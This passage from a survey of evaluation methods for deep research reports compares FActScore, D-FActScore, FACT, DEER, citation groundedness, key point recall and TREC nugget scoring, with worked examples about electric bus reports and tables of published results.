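Core rests on the assumption that a text is accurate if its separate facts are. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found that this assumption fails when people share a name. They asked Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley and gave it passages from Wikipedia. The model wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer of that name and the death year to a man in American football. Wikipedia supports every fact in the biography, so its FActScore is 100 percent even though the person it describes never existed.

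Chiang and Lee's repair, D-FActScore, splits the facts into groups before checking them. Two facts belong to the same group if a reader with no other knowledge would think they concern the same person. The program then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the group against that page alone. In symbols, for a text y with the list of atomic facts A(y):

- D-FActScore(y) = (1 ÷ |A(y)|) × Σ 1[Cᵢ supports a], where the sum runs over every fact a in every group i, and Cᵢ is the page matched to group i

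A biography that mixes facts about two people can get credit only for the facts about one of them. If a text clearly describes two people in turn, it can get credit for the facts about both, because they form two groups, each with its own page.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, shared by 4.6 people on average, and asked several models for biographies. Human annotators labeled 100 biographies from each of three models. An automatic version, which uses GPT-3.5 for the splitting and grouping, then scored the same biographies.

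| | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | D-FActScore, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 88.5 |
| Llama-2-13b | 94.8 | 78.4 | 86.4 |

Llama beats Tulu on FActScore but loses to it on D-FActScore. According to Chiang and Lee, Llama mostly copies sentences from the passages, so nearly every fact has a source. Tulu copies less faithfully but is better at keeping facts about different people separate. The automatic version of D-FActScore ranks the three models correctly, but its scores are 4 to 8 points too high, so it misses some cases where facts about different people are mixed. The size of the drop from FActScore to D-FActScore isn't typical of ordinary texts, because the test deliberately used only ambiguous names.

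The same mistake could easily occur in a bus report. Manufacturers may sell one model in several lengths and battery sizes, and a report could combine the price of the small version with the range of the large one. Both figures would have a source, but the city could not buy a bus with that price and that range. D-FActScore would be hard to apply here because it relies on Wikipedia having a separate page for each person. On the open web, a program would first have to work out which pages are about which version, a problem that Chiang and Lee leave for later work.

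They also describe an error that their method can't detect. A text could state that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true and about the right things, but the second doesn't explain the first. Zheng and colleagues' reordered stories have the same kind of flaw.

### Statements that nobody can check

A research report also contains sentences that no source could confirm or refute. If a bus report advises the city to start with its shortest routes, FActScore's splitting step may count this advice as a "fact". The source is unlikely to contain the advice, so the report loses points for it. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) designed *VeriScore* for texts that mix verifiable and unverifiable content. It extracts only the claims that evidence could prove true or false.

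This is fairer to a report that offers analysis, but it makes the extraction step more important. A program has to decide whether "Electric buses have proved themselves in cold climates" is a claim or an opinion, and that decision can change the score. Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore often extracts different claims when it is run again on the same text. Restricting the score to verifiable claims also leaves recommendations unscored. Report C's recommendation contradicts its own cost figures, but VeriScore would exclude it, and reports B and C would still tie.

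### FACT: checking the citations

The methods so far check a text against a source that the evaluator chooses. A deep research report cites its own sources, so an evaluator can instead check whether each cited page supports the statement that cites it. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness). Experts wrote the benchmark's 100 research tasks, which cover 22 fields and are half in Chinese and half in English. A companion method, RACE, has a language model score the quality of the writing and analysis against a reference report.

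FACT has four steps:

1. A language model extracts every statement that has a citation and pairs it with the address of the cited page.
2. If several statements cite the same page for exactly the same fact, the model keeps only one of them.
3. A program downloads the text of each cited page.
4. The model decides whether the page contains enough evidence for the statement, with "support" and "not support" as the only options.

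Citation accuracy is the share of pairs that pass. The number of effective citations is the average number of passing pairs per report. Step 2 removes the simplest kind of repetition, but a report can still repeat a fact and cite a different page each time.

Citation accuracy and the number of effective citations need to be read together. In Du and colleagues' results, Perplexity had the highest citation accuracy of four commercial deep research systems, at 90 percent, but only 31 effective citations per report. Gemini had an accuracy of 81 percent and 111 effective citations. These figures imply that an average Gemini report contained about 25 unsupported citations and an average Perplexity report about three. A reader who wants a wide range of sources might prefer Gemini, while one who intends to quote the report without checking it might prefer Perplexity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an ordinary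 search tool was more accurate than all four, at 94 percent, but had fewer than ten effective citations. As with FActScore, high accuracy is easier to achieve for a system that makes few claims.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, later took the commercial systems' reports from the benchmark and rescored them, so that the same judge model had scored every system in their own comparison. The results were quite different:

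| | Accuracy, Du and colleagues | Accuracy, Shi and colleagues | Effective citations, Du and colleagues | Effective citations, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 90.2 | 76.0 | 31.3 | 21.7 |
| Grok | 83.6 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| Gemini | 81.4 | 72.1 | 111.2 | 53.4 |
| OpenAI | 78.0 | 73.2 | 40.8 | 31.7 |

Grok fell from second place to last in accuracy, and OpenAI rose from last to second. The choice of judge may explain part of the change. Some of the cited pages may also have changed or disappeared, and the benchmark may have held newer reports by then. Differences of a few points in citation accuracy between two papers mean little.

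A judge's prior knowledge can also influence its verdicts. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini source documents that contradicted common knowledge, each with one summary that agreed with the document and another that was true but unsupported by it. The judge preferred the unsupported summary in about 3 percent of cases, compared with only 0.2 percent when the documents were accurate. The effect is small, but it could lead a judge to accept a citation because the claim is well known, even though the claim doesn't appear on the cited page.

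FACT would have large gaps even with a flawless judge. It doesn't check statements without citations, so a system can avoid a penalty by leaving its doubtful claims uncited. A claim can also pass the citation check and still be false, since the cited page may itself be wrong.

### Claims that need several sources

FACT tests one citation at a time, so it has the same weakness as Fan and colleagues' method. If a correct claim combines information from two pages, FACT could mark both citations as unsupported.

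Shi and colleagues raise this objection to explain a result of their own. Their system, DualGraph, keeps a map of the concepts it has found and the relations between them, and uses gaps in the map to decide what to search for next. They compared it with a version without the map:

| | Citation accuracy | Effective citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, without the map | 59.96 | 62.96 |
| GPT-4.1, with the map | 56.23 | 76.33 |
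| GPT-5, without the map | 61.15 | 66.06 |
| GPT-5, with the map | 57.55 | 79.65 |

The map added about 13 effective citations per report and lowered accuracy by almost 4 points. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to FACT, because a system that connects more sources writes more claims that no single source supports. They report that checking the sources jointly confirms this.

The objection is sound in principle, but it probably doesn't explain everything. With GPT-5, reports had about 108 citations without the map and 138 with it, calculated from the figures, and only about 45 percent of the additional citations passed. Some of the failures may well be combined claims, while others may be ordinary errors that come with writing more. DualGraph's accuracy was only about 60 percent even without the map, compared with 72 to 76 percent for Gemini, OpenAI and Perplexity in the same table.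 Those systems also combine sources and were subject to the same one-at-a-time check.

Checking all of a claim's sources together would assess combined claims more fairly. But a report could then attach three irrelevant pages to a claim that one good page supports, and the claim would pass with all four citations. Evaluators therefore need to check both whether the sources together support the claim and whether each source contributes something. A joint check can also repeat the Dick Hanley mistake. Chiang and Lee note that citation recall, which tests whether the cited documents fully support the text, has the same weakness as FActScore when those documents describe different people.

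### DEER: claims with and without citations

Writers rarely repeat a citation in every sentence. A writer might cite an operator's accounts for the energy cost of an electric bus, then add in the next sentence, without a citation, that the saving grows with the length of the route. FACT would skip that second sentence. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to check such sentences too.

DEER has 50 tasks in 13 subjects, which experts adapted from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. Most of its score comes from a language model that grades the writing and reasoning against a fixed rubric. Two of its seven dimensions, information integrity and information sufficiency, come from checking claims. To do this, a model splits the whole report into claims and assigns each one to a type:

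- A: the sentence itself contains a citation
- B: the supporting citation is elsewhere in the same section
- C: the supporting citation is in an earlier section
- D: the claim only summarizes or introduces other parts of the report
- E: the claim needs no citation, for instance because it is common knowledge or the writer's own finding
- F: the claim needs a source, but the report gives none

For types B and C, the model identifies the earlier sentences that the claim depends on and adds their citations to the sources to check, along with any in the claim's own sentence. Han and colleagues call this back-tracking.

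Claim factuality is the share of claims of types A to C that are supported. Evidence coverage is the share of all claims in the report that are of types A to C. Other scores measure the share of citations that support their claims, the reliability of the sources, and how evenly the report relies on them.

Claim factuality excludes unsourced claims of type F, however doubtful they are. Each one lowers evidence coverage, but only as much as a harmless summary of type D or an original piece of analysis of type E does. A low evidence coverage score could therefore mean that the report makes many unsupported assertions or that it contains a lot of original analysis.

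DEER also rewards quantity, which brings back the problem of choosing K. A report gets one point, up to a maximum of ten, for every 15 supported claims or part of 15, so it needs at least 136 for full marks. If all their supported facts counted, bus report A would get one point for its 10 facts and report B three points for its 36. Report B would score poorly on this part even though it covers everything the city needs.

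Han and colleagues tested the steps separately against human labels. Annotators extracted 728 claims from two reports, and DEER's chosen model, GPT-5-mini, found 91 percent of them. The model was less reliable at assigning the types, which determine whether DEER checks a claim, with an F1 score of about 68 out of 100. For 131 type B and C claims that the model had classified correctly, back-tracking found about 74 percent of the correct citations, and about 71 percent of the citations it returned were correct.

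To test DEER's verification step, two experts checked 100 claims and found 82 supported and five unsupported, leaving 13 without a verdict. DEER's chosen set-up agreed with the experts 77.0 percent of the time. A checker that called every claim supported would have agreed with them on 94 percent of the 87 claims that had a verdict. Most of DEER's errors must therefore be rejections of supported claims, and a report with no unsupported claims would score only about 0.8 for claim factuality.

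Five unsupported claims are too few to show whether the checker detects errors, so Han and colleagues made more by reversing the meaning of supported claims or changing their numbers. The checker's accuracy on this second set was 88.5 percent. But real errors, such as a figure that applies to a different year, can be subtler than a reversed sentence.

Part of the inaccuracy comes from saving money. The chosen set-up gives the model only the two most relevant passages of each page, about 1,000 tokens each, and costs $0.95 per 1,000 claims. Giving the model the full page raises F1 for the verdicts from 87 to 92 but costs $3.46. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in other checkers that are given only short passages. The verification prompt also gives the model one web page at a time, so combined claims are still harder to verify.

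A low score for information integrity in DEER doesn't mean that a report is false. GPT-5 without web access scored 2.1 out of 10 on this measure, compared with 7.1 for OpenAI's deep research system, but it scored higher for analytical soundness (6.2 compared with 5.3). Without a search tool, GPT-5 had few sources to cite, and DEER can't count a claim as supported without a source.

### Citation faithfulness and claim groundedness

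An unsupported claim can have a citation that fails or no citation at all. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, measure these two problems separately in MR DRE, a test of how well deep research systems revise their reports. Their method adapts VeriScore. A language model extracts the claims and any pages they cite, and a judge labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence. Two ratios follow:

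- citation faithfulness = supported claims ÷ claims with at least one citation
- claim groundedness = supported claims ÷ all claims

Only a cited claim can count as supported, so for a single report, groundedness equals faithfulness multiplied by the share of claims with a citation. The judge considers all the pages that a claim cites, so combined claims are more likely to count as supported than under FACT.

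A made-up example shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Suppose another bus report makes 40 claims. Of these, 24 have one citation each, and 18 of those citations are good. Ten more have no citation but rely on earlier sentences with good citations, and those citations support nine of the ten. The last six have no source anywhere. The right-hand column shows what happens if the writer deletes the six bad citations and leaves the text as it is.

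| | Original report | After deleting the bad citations |
|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy (FACT) | 18 ÷ 24 = 0.75 | 18 ÷ 18 = 1.00 |
| Claim factuality (DEER) | 27 ÷ 34 = 0.79 | 27 ÷ 28 = 0.96 |
| Evidence coverage (DEER) | 34 ÷ 40 = 0.85 | 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70 |
| Citation faithfulness (MR DRE) | 18 ÷ 24 = 0.75 | 18 ÷ 18 = 1.00 |
| Claim groundedness (MR DRE) | 18 ÷ 40 = 0.45 | 18 ÷ 40 = 0.45 |

The report is now slightly worse, because readers can no longer check the six claims and find the problem, yet three of the five scores have gone up. Groundedness doesn't change, so it is the hardest of these scores to improve by hiding weak sources. It is also the strictest, since it doesn't credit the nine sound claims that DEER would trace to an earlier citation.

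The difference is large in real reports too. These are the scores of four systems on the questions of ResearchRubrics, one of three benchmarks in the study:

| | Citation faithfulness | Claim groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o4-mini version) | 63.6 | 28.8 |
| DR Tulu | 64.7 | 46.3 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 71.7 | 56.4 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 72.5 | 39.7 |

OpenAI's system and the open DR Tulu score almost the same on faithfulness. They differ by more than 17 points on groundedness because OpenAI's system left more than half of its claims uncited.

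Chen and colleagues then asked the systems to revise their reports, as a dissatisfied user might. They asked for specific missing content, for a change to the format only, or just for the system to reflect on the report and revise it. The systems nearly always carried out the specific requests, but they damaged other parts of the report. When OpenAI's system had to change only the format, its faithfulness on ResearchRubrics fell by 19.9 points and its groundedness by 13.0.

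Perplexity's system did worst after the general request to reflect. Its faithfulness on the same questions fell by 55.6 points, and across the benchmarks 68 percent of its revised reports had no citations left. A report without citations has no cited claims, so its faithfulness would be zero divided by zero. The steep fall suggests that Chen and colleagues counted such reports as zero. In that case, a low average could mean that many citations are wrong or many reports have none, and readers need the number of citations to tell which.

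The verdicts may be wrong because a small model, used to save money, summarizes each cited page before the judge reads it, and the summary may leave out the detail that supports a claim. Two of the researchers agreed with at least 95 percent of the 60 judge decisions they checked, but those decisions were about whether a report covered required content, not whether a source supported a claim.

Chen and colleagues also tried having a separate language model, one that was good at following instructions, revise the reports. On a smaller set of 75 questions, they asked for one missing piece of content to be added to each of the OpenAI system's reports. After the separate model's edits, the reports no longer met 10.7 percent of the content requirements they had met before, compared with 29.6 percent when OpenAI's system revised its own reports. Coverage of the required content rose by 5.1 points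 instead of falling by 3.7. But citation faithfulness fell by 30.4 points, compared with 22.2 without the separate model, so a larger share of the cited claims lacked support.

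## Key point recall: the share of needed points that a report contains

Finding omissions requires a list of what a report should contain. *LONG2RAG* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compiled such lists from web pages and introduced key point recall. Other researchers now use this score for deep research reports, but it depends heavily on where the list comes from and how strictly a judge applies it.

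### Making the list

The benchmark tests how well a language model uses documents supplied with a question. Its 280 questions need long answers and cover ten areas, including economics, biology and film. One example is how central banks use interest rates to control inflation and what limits this approach has. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions, using real ones from Reddit as examples, so the tested systems were unlikely to have seen them in training. For each question, the researchers searched the web and kept the five most relevant pages, which averaged 2,444 words.

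They define a key point as a concise, self-contained piece of information that is "both necessary and sufficient to formulate a complete and accurate answer". Taken literally, this can't be right, since no single point is sufficient when a question needs several. Their comparison with the points on an examiner's marking scheme is clearer. Each list takes four steps:

1. GPT-4 Turbo extracts points that help to answer the question from each document. It does this several times, looking for points it missed before.
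2. The same model merges duplicates. For the 560 questions that the researchers started with, this left 28,611 points.
3. A second model, Llama 3 70B, judges whether each point directly helps to answer the question. A program keeps the point if the model's probability for "yes", as opposed to "no", reaches 0.7. This left 8,457 points.
4. Annotators, all college students of English, check that the document really contains the point and that the point answers the question directly instead of giving background.

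Four annotators took part, but only two produced work good enough to use, so the benchmark has 280 questions instead of 560. For those questions, 3,651 points had passed the filter. The annotators kept 2,055 of them (56 percent), or about seven per question.

The language model was good at finding candidate key points but poor at selecting the ones an answer needs. In a check on ten questions, it found 98.5 percent of the key points that people found in the same documents. But annotators rejected 44 percent of the points they checked, even after a filter had removed most of the other candidates, so an unchecked list could be almost half background.

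People also disagree about what an answer needs. On 200 points that both annotators labeled, their agreement was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, one planner may consider depot charging essential to a decision about buses, while another may see it as a detail for later. Such disagreements change the list of needed points and therefore the score of every report.

### The formula and the three bus reports

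For an answer y to a question with the key points x₁ to xₙ:

- key point recall of y = (1 ÷ n) × Σ I(xᵢ, y), where the sum runs over all n points
- key point recall of a system = the average over all questions

I(xᵢ, y) equals 1 if the answer entails the point and 0 if it doesn't. An answer entails a point if anyone who accepts the answer must also accept the point, even if the wording differs. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, reads the whole answer and decides this for each point.

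| | Key points in the report | Key point recall | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Report B | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Report C | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Report A falls from first place to last. Report B's four unsupported facts don't affect its recall, because the judge looks only for the five points. Report C still ties with report B even though its recommendation contradicts its own figures, because the contradiction doesn't remove any of the points.

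Qi and colleagues tested nine models and told each to include as many important points from the documents as possible. GPT-4o had the highest recall, 0.579, and the smallest model, Qwen2 1.5B, had the lowest, 0.262. These models are long out of date, but even the best one left out about four in ten points when it had all the documents. Ju and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they gave a model passages that answered every sub-question.

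One of the experiments also tests the score itself, because a coverage score should fall when the writer has less information. GPT-4o's recall fell to 0.342 when it received summaries of the documents instead of the full text, and to 0.403 when it received short snippets.

### A stricter and a more lenient judge

Two annotators reviewed 180 of the GPT-4o judge's verdicts and found 87 percent correct. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.61. With about seven points per question, 87 percent accuracy means roughly one wrong verdict per answer, and each verdict moves an answer's score by about 14 percentage points. The recall of a single report is therefore only a rough estimate, though averages over 280 questions are much steadier.

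The researchers also had Llama 3 70B judge the same answers:

| Answers by | Recall, GPT-4o as judge | Recall, Llama 3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.579 | 0.663 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.477 | 0.568 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.469 | 0.578 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.449 | 0.562 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.434 | 0.559 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.262 | 0.342 |

The ranking of the nine models stayed the same, except that Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo swapped places. GPT-4o also came first when Llama was the judge, so its lead wasn't due only to a judge favoring its own answers.

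Llama was a more lenient judge than GPT-4o and raised every score by 8 to 13 points. It also narrowed the gaps between the models in the middle. Claude 3 Sonnet led Phi-3-mini by 4.3 points with GPT-4o as judge, but by only 0.9 points with Llama. A lenient judge probably accepts vague mentions, which most models manage, so their scores differ less. As with FActScore, a recall of 0.55 means little without knowing which model was the judge.

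### Length, and key point precision

The easiest way to include more points is to write more. For some of the tested models, recall rose almost in proportion to answer length, though not for Qwen2 72B. Part of this increase is legitimate, because a longer answer has room for more of what the reader needs. But the formula doesn't penalize padding, so a report that copied out all five documents would score 1.0.

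Qi and colleagues respond with two further scores. Key point precision starts from the points that the answer makes and gives the share of them that the retrieved documents contain. Key point F1 is the harmonic mean of this precision and key point recall. They calculated both for two models:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.579 | 0.379 | 939 |
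| Phi-3-mini | 0.337 | 0.434 | 0.354 | 833 |

GPT-4o's lead shrinks from 14.5 points on recall to 2.5 on F1. The F1 figures are lower than the harmonic means of the averages in the table, presumably because the researchers calculated F1 for each question and then averaged the scores. They attribute GPT-4o's lower precision to the fact that it tends to add its own knowledge to what the documents contain.

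The problem with this repair is that key point precision differs from factual precision. A true and useful point from outside the documents lowers it just as much as an invented or irrelevant one. Suppose that five points are needed and report A makes only two of them and no other points, so its precision is 1.0 and its F1 is 0.57. If report B makes ten points, including all five needed ones, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. But if report B makes 13 points, its F1 drops to 0.56, below report A's, even if the extra points are all correct and of interest to the city.

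### From answers to reports: DeepResearchGym

Qi and colleagues gave every model the same documents, but deep research systems find their own, and search results on the live web change from day to day. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) therefore provides a search engine over fixed copies of the web, mainly ClueWeb22, a 2022 collection with about 87 million English pages. It also adapts key point recall to full reports.

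The benchmark's questions are real Bing queries, such as "Why is there a chip shortage" and "Does religion cause war". They were chosen because people clicked on many different pages after typing them. The benchmark uses 1,000 of about 96,000 such queries, taking those in the test set with the most clicked pages.

The clicked pages also supply the key points, on the assumption that they contain what the searchers wanted to know. This bases the list on the needs of real people, unlike a list from an automatic search. But people click on a page because its title looks promising, before they know whether it answers their question. A language model extracts the points with nearly the same prompt Qi and colleagues used, then merges duplicates. The paper describes no human check like the one that removed 44 percent of the points in the earlier benchmark, so the lists probably contain more background.

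The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, labels each of the M points as supported, omitted or contradicted by the report. This gives two scores:

- key point recall = supported points ÷ M
- key point contradiction = contradicted points ÷ M

*DeepResearch Arena* (2025) uses the same three labels. They distinguish a bus report that doesn't mention winter range from one that claims cold weather doesn't affect range. Both get zero for that point under the original formula, although the second is more dangerous to the city.

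The table gives results for four of the seven systems, each with its own commercial search engine. Search-R1 writes short answers and serves as a lower limit.

| | Key point recall | Contradiction | Clarity | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 72.5 | 1.12 | 89.5 | 55.7 |
| GPT-Researcher | 60.6 | 1.52 | 86.4 | 89.1 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4 with search) | 40.0 | 1.69 | 70.1 | 57.7 |
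| Search-R1 | 5.5 | 0.81 | 9.5 | 0.0 |

The table's ranking of systems is out of date. By early 2026, Shi and colleagues said their own system's performance was nearly saturated on the benchmark's coverage-related criteria, such as depth and breadth.

Ning and colleagues conclude from the gap between Perplexity's recall and clarity scores that fluent writing has outpaced the gathering of content. That may be true, but the gap doesn't establish it. Recall is the percentage of needed points that a report contains, while clarity is a judge's mark out of ten, multiplied by ten. A stricter clarity prompt could close the gap without any change to the reports.

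Contradiction scores can also mislead, because a system that addresses few points can contradict only a few. Search-R1 seems to contradict fewer points than Perplexity only for this reason. Of the points that each system either supported or contradicted, Search-R1 contradicted about 13 percent and Perplexity about 1.5 percent.

Ning and colleagues then had five of the systems search the fixed web collection instead. Recall rose for four of them, including OpenDeepSearch, which went from 32.9 to 42.8. They treat the stable order of the systems as evidence that their search engine is good enough, which seems fair. But the clicked pages come from that same collection, so part of the gain may come from the systems now reading the pages that the list came from.

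### Key point recall and human preferences

To compare the scores with human judgment, annotators read two reports by different systems on each of 210 queries and chose the better one for informativeness, coherence and accuracy. All seven annotators were co-authors of the paper. Three of them judged each pair without knowing which systems had written the reports, and they agreed closely, with an agreement score (kappa) of 0.87. The researchers then calculated how well each automatic score agreed with the human choices:

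| Score | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.89 |
| Citation precision | 0.86 |
| Citation recall | 0.86 |
| Insightfulness | 0.84 |
| Key point recall | 0.72 |

If each side wins about half of the pairs, a kappa of 0.72 means that the annotators preferred the report with the higher key point recall about 86 percent of the time. That is good agreement, but it is the lowest of the five, even though the paper calls key point recall its primary measure of user satisfaction. Contradiction isn't in the table because the judge produced too many ties.

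Key point recall may be a poorer guide to quality than clarity is. Or the annotators may have chosen well-written reports with gaps, since they didn't have the list of key points and readers cannot easily notice what a report omits. The study can't separate these explanations because the annotators gave only one overall preference and didn't judge completeness. The results would also be more convincing if the annotators had not designed the scores.

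*DR3-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. Each of its 100 tasks comes with a few user files and a fixed collection of web pages. Some pages contain what the report needs, and others are misleading or irrelevant. The researchers added more of the unhelpful pages, so the needed information was still there but became harder to find.

When the collection grew from 64,000 to 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4's coverage of the points from the web pages fell from 55.3 to 41.8 percent. But an LLM judge, which read the reports without a list of those points, rated their depth of analysis slightly higher, up from 70.7 to 72.0. The next three models in the ranking showed the same pattern.

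### A report that was too up to date

Ning and colleagues publish one report in full with its key points and scores. The query, "Why Have Used Car Prices Increased?", did not specify a date. GPT-Researcher, an open-source system, searched the live web in April 2025. Its report attributed that year's rise mainly to new US tariffs, which made new cars more expensive and sent buyers to the used market, and partly to lasting effects of the pandemic.

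The 13 key points came from the 2022 web collection, and many of them concern Britain in 2021. They include the expansion of London's low-emission zone, the prospects for cars under £6,000 and the crowds at car dealers after they reopened on April 12. The report contained 6 of the 13, for a recall of 0.46. The judge gave it 9 out of 10 for both clarity and insight.

Someone who asked this question in 2025 would have found the tariffs more useful than the low-emission zone, but tariffs aren't on the list, so the system would have had to make its report worse to gain points. This problem mostly disappears on the fixed collection, because the system can read only pages from the same period. It remains whenever researchers use an old list to score a system that searches the live web.

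Two of the six favorable verdicts also look wrong. The judge marked "the rise of online dealers" as supported, but the report never mentions online dealers, although it cites a website called Digital Dealer. The judge also accepted the point that the pandemic caused a 25 percent rise in prices in 2021, but the report describes the factory closures without mentioning that rise. Without these two verdicts, recall would be 0.31.

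### What the documents decide

Even an up-to-date list depends on which documents it comes from. *RubricAtlas* (2026) measured this with checklists of questions drawn from expert reports. It kept the systems' reports and the judge's verdicts fixed and changed only which expert reports the questions came from. A single expert report typically covered about half of the full checklist. Ranking the systems with questions from one expert report gave a Kendall's tau of 0.59 to 0.79 against the ranking from the full checklist, depending on how many reports of that type there were. About ten expert reports recovered much of the full coverage and ranking.

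These were checklist questions, not key points, but the same should hold for any list drawn from few sources. Qi and colleagues' benchmark has five pages per question, which may be enough to test whether a model uses the documents it is given, but is a weak basis for deciding what a good report on electric buses must contain.

*DREAM* (2026) replaces aging lists with new ones made from current evidence. An AI agent searches the web for the essential facts and turns each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the report mentions a deadline in January 2026. The score is the share of questions answered "yes". Such a search would have put tariffs on the used-car list. But the agent can miss the same things as the system it evaluates, since both rely on similar models and search engines. And if the list changes with the news, a score from March isn't comparable with one from September.

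Valid content that isn't on the list doesn't raise recall, whatever the source of the list. Suppose a report on buses warns that the local power grid can't supply the depot. If the list was drawn from source pages that don't mention the grid, the warning doesn't count, although it might settle the whole question.

Key point recall counts a false point in the documents like any other. If a manufacturer's brochure states that cold weather doesn't affect range, a report that repeats this gains recall, and a report that corrects it is marked as contradicting the point. Ning and colleagues' merging prompt reduces this problem when sources disagree by instructing the model to combine conflicting points into one that gives both sides, along the lines of "some sources claim X, while others claim Y". A report can then get credit for describing the dispute, but if it correctly takes one side without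 mentioning the other, a strict judge should mark the point as omitted.

Key point recall also gives every point the same weight, so a bus report that leaves out the purchase cost and one that leaves out depot charging both score 0.8. Qi and colleagues' annotators made a crude distinction in importance by removing points that only give background. The TREC evaluations separate vital from optional nuggets, and *DRBench Pro* (2026) weights points by their place in a tree of related knowledge.

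Extraction can also produce points that nobody needs. In a worked example from Xie and colleagues, a user asks for the story behind China's high-speed rail network and attaches two maps and a video. One required point is that the map colors the lines by speed, and the report lost credit for not mentioning this. The researchers had checked all the points by hand for accuracy, but that doesn't ensure that a reader needs them.

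### When a point is only half there

A report often covers only part of a key point. In one example from Qi and colleagues, the key point lists five licensing terms that independent musicians need to understand, and the answer explains two of them. In another, the key point names specific types of income statement analysis, but the answer gives only general advice on reading the statement. Under their formula, both answers score zero, the same as an answer that leaves out the subject.

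Benchmarks differ in how they score a criterion that a report partly meets. Chen and colleagues give it half a mark in their test of how systems revise reports. *DRBench Pro* labels it as partly satisfied but counts it as zero.

Xie and colleagues' rule is less clear. Their judge gives each point 1, 0.5 or 0, and the formula counts only the points that score 1. The judge's prompt at first requires that no significant detail is missing. But for borderline cases, it instructs the judge to give full marks if the report covers more than half of the core meaning or if there is a "reasonable semantic connection", and to "prefer false positives over false negatives". A point can therefore score 1 and be counted even if the report covers only 60 percent of its core meaning.

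The rail example shows how much the convention matters. The judge compared the report with 12 points from the user's files and 6 from the web pages. It found 8 of the 18 fully covered, 7 half covered and 3 missing. The same verdicts give very different scores:

| Convention | User's files | Web pages | All 18 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only full coverage counts | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Half coverage counts half | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
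| Half coverage counts fully | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

One of the half marks is also doubtful, because the point dates the map of the Chinese network to November 2023 and the report dates it to November 2009. Under the prompt's rules, information that contradicts a point should get 0.

Xie and colleagues report that their automatic scores agree closely with experts' scores. However, the paper describes this check in one place as using 50 reports and four experts, and in another as using 30 reports and two experts, so it is hard to know how much to rely on it.

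*LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) aims to make the matching more reliable. It splits both the reference and the answer into separate facts. For each reference fact, a program selects a few facts from the answer with similar wording, and a language model checks whether they entail it, alone or in combination. If they don't, the program selects facts with similar meaning and the model checks again. Checking combinations is useful for long reports, where the price of a bus might be in one section and the subsidy in another.

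With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the stepwise method identified correct matches more accurately than a single prompt that contained all the facts from both texts. On questions with lists of short answers, its F1 was 0.86, compared with 0.52 for the single prompt, partly because the model often matched a reference fact to itself instead of to something in the answer. The advantage was much smaller on ExpertQA, a set of specialists' questions with paragraph answers, where the stepwise method had 0.53 and the single prompt had 0.42. Of the three datasets, ExpertQA has the answers most like research reports, though they contain only about six claims each. The correct labels came from another language model, which the researchers had checked against their own judgments on 160 pairs of facts.

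The choice of model again changed how strict the matching was. In 50 difficult cases from each dataset, Gemini wrongly accepted a match 28 percent of the time, often because it matched a general statement to a specific one. Another model, Qwen 2.5 32B, did so in 6 to 14 percent of cases but wrongly rejected more matches, especially on ExpertQA. Ardestani and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between precision and recall. A coverage score based on Gemini's matches would therefore make a report look more complete than it is, while one based on Qwen's might count an expert's paraphrase as an omission.

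People don't apply one standard either. Most disagreements between the researchers and the language models arose because the researchers accepted a match that the models rejected. In one case, an answer correctly described where the town of Pittston is but left out Luzerne County, which the reference named. Only the researchers counted this as a match. Neither verdict is clearly wrong, because the right one depends on what the reader needs the fact for. A bus report that includes a warning about shorter range in winter but no figure would raise the same dispute, and a city planning its routes would need the figure.

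## Nuggets in the TREC 2024 evaluation: automatic coverage scores against human assessors

Key point recall is a recent version of an older idea. Since 2003, information retrieval researchers have scored answers against lists of needed facts, which they call nuggets. In 2024, they had a language model both list the nuggets and score the answers, then compared its scores with those of trained assessors at a US government agency. The scores agreed closely for whole systems but much less for single answers. All the answers were short.

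### The nugget method and AutoNuggetizer

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of shared experiments. The organizers set a task, research groups submit their systems' answers, and NIST's assessors judge them. A "run" is one complete set of answers from one system.

The 2003 round included questions that ask for a definition or description, which have no single correct answer. The assessors first read the relevant documents and listed the nuggets, which are facts that an assessor can mark as present in or absent from an answer. They labeled a nugget "vital" if an answer can't be good without it and "okay" if it is worth including but not essential. Then they marked the nuggets that each answer contained, whatever the wording.

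Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automate both steps with a program called AutoNuggetizer:

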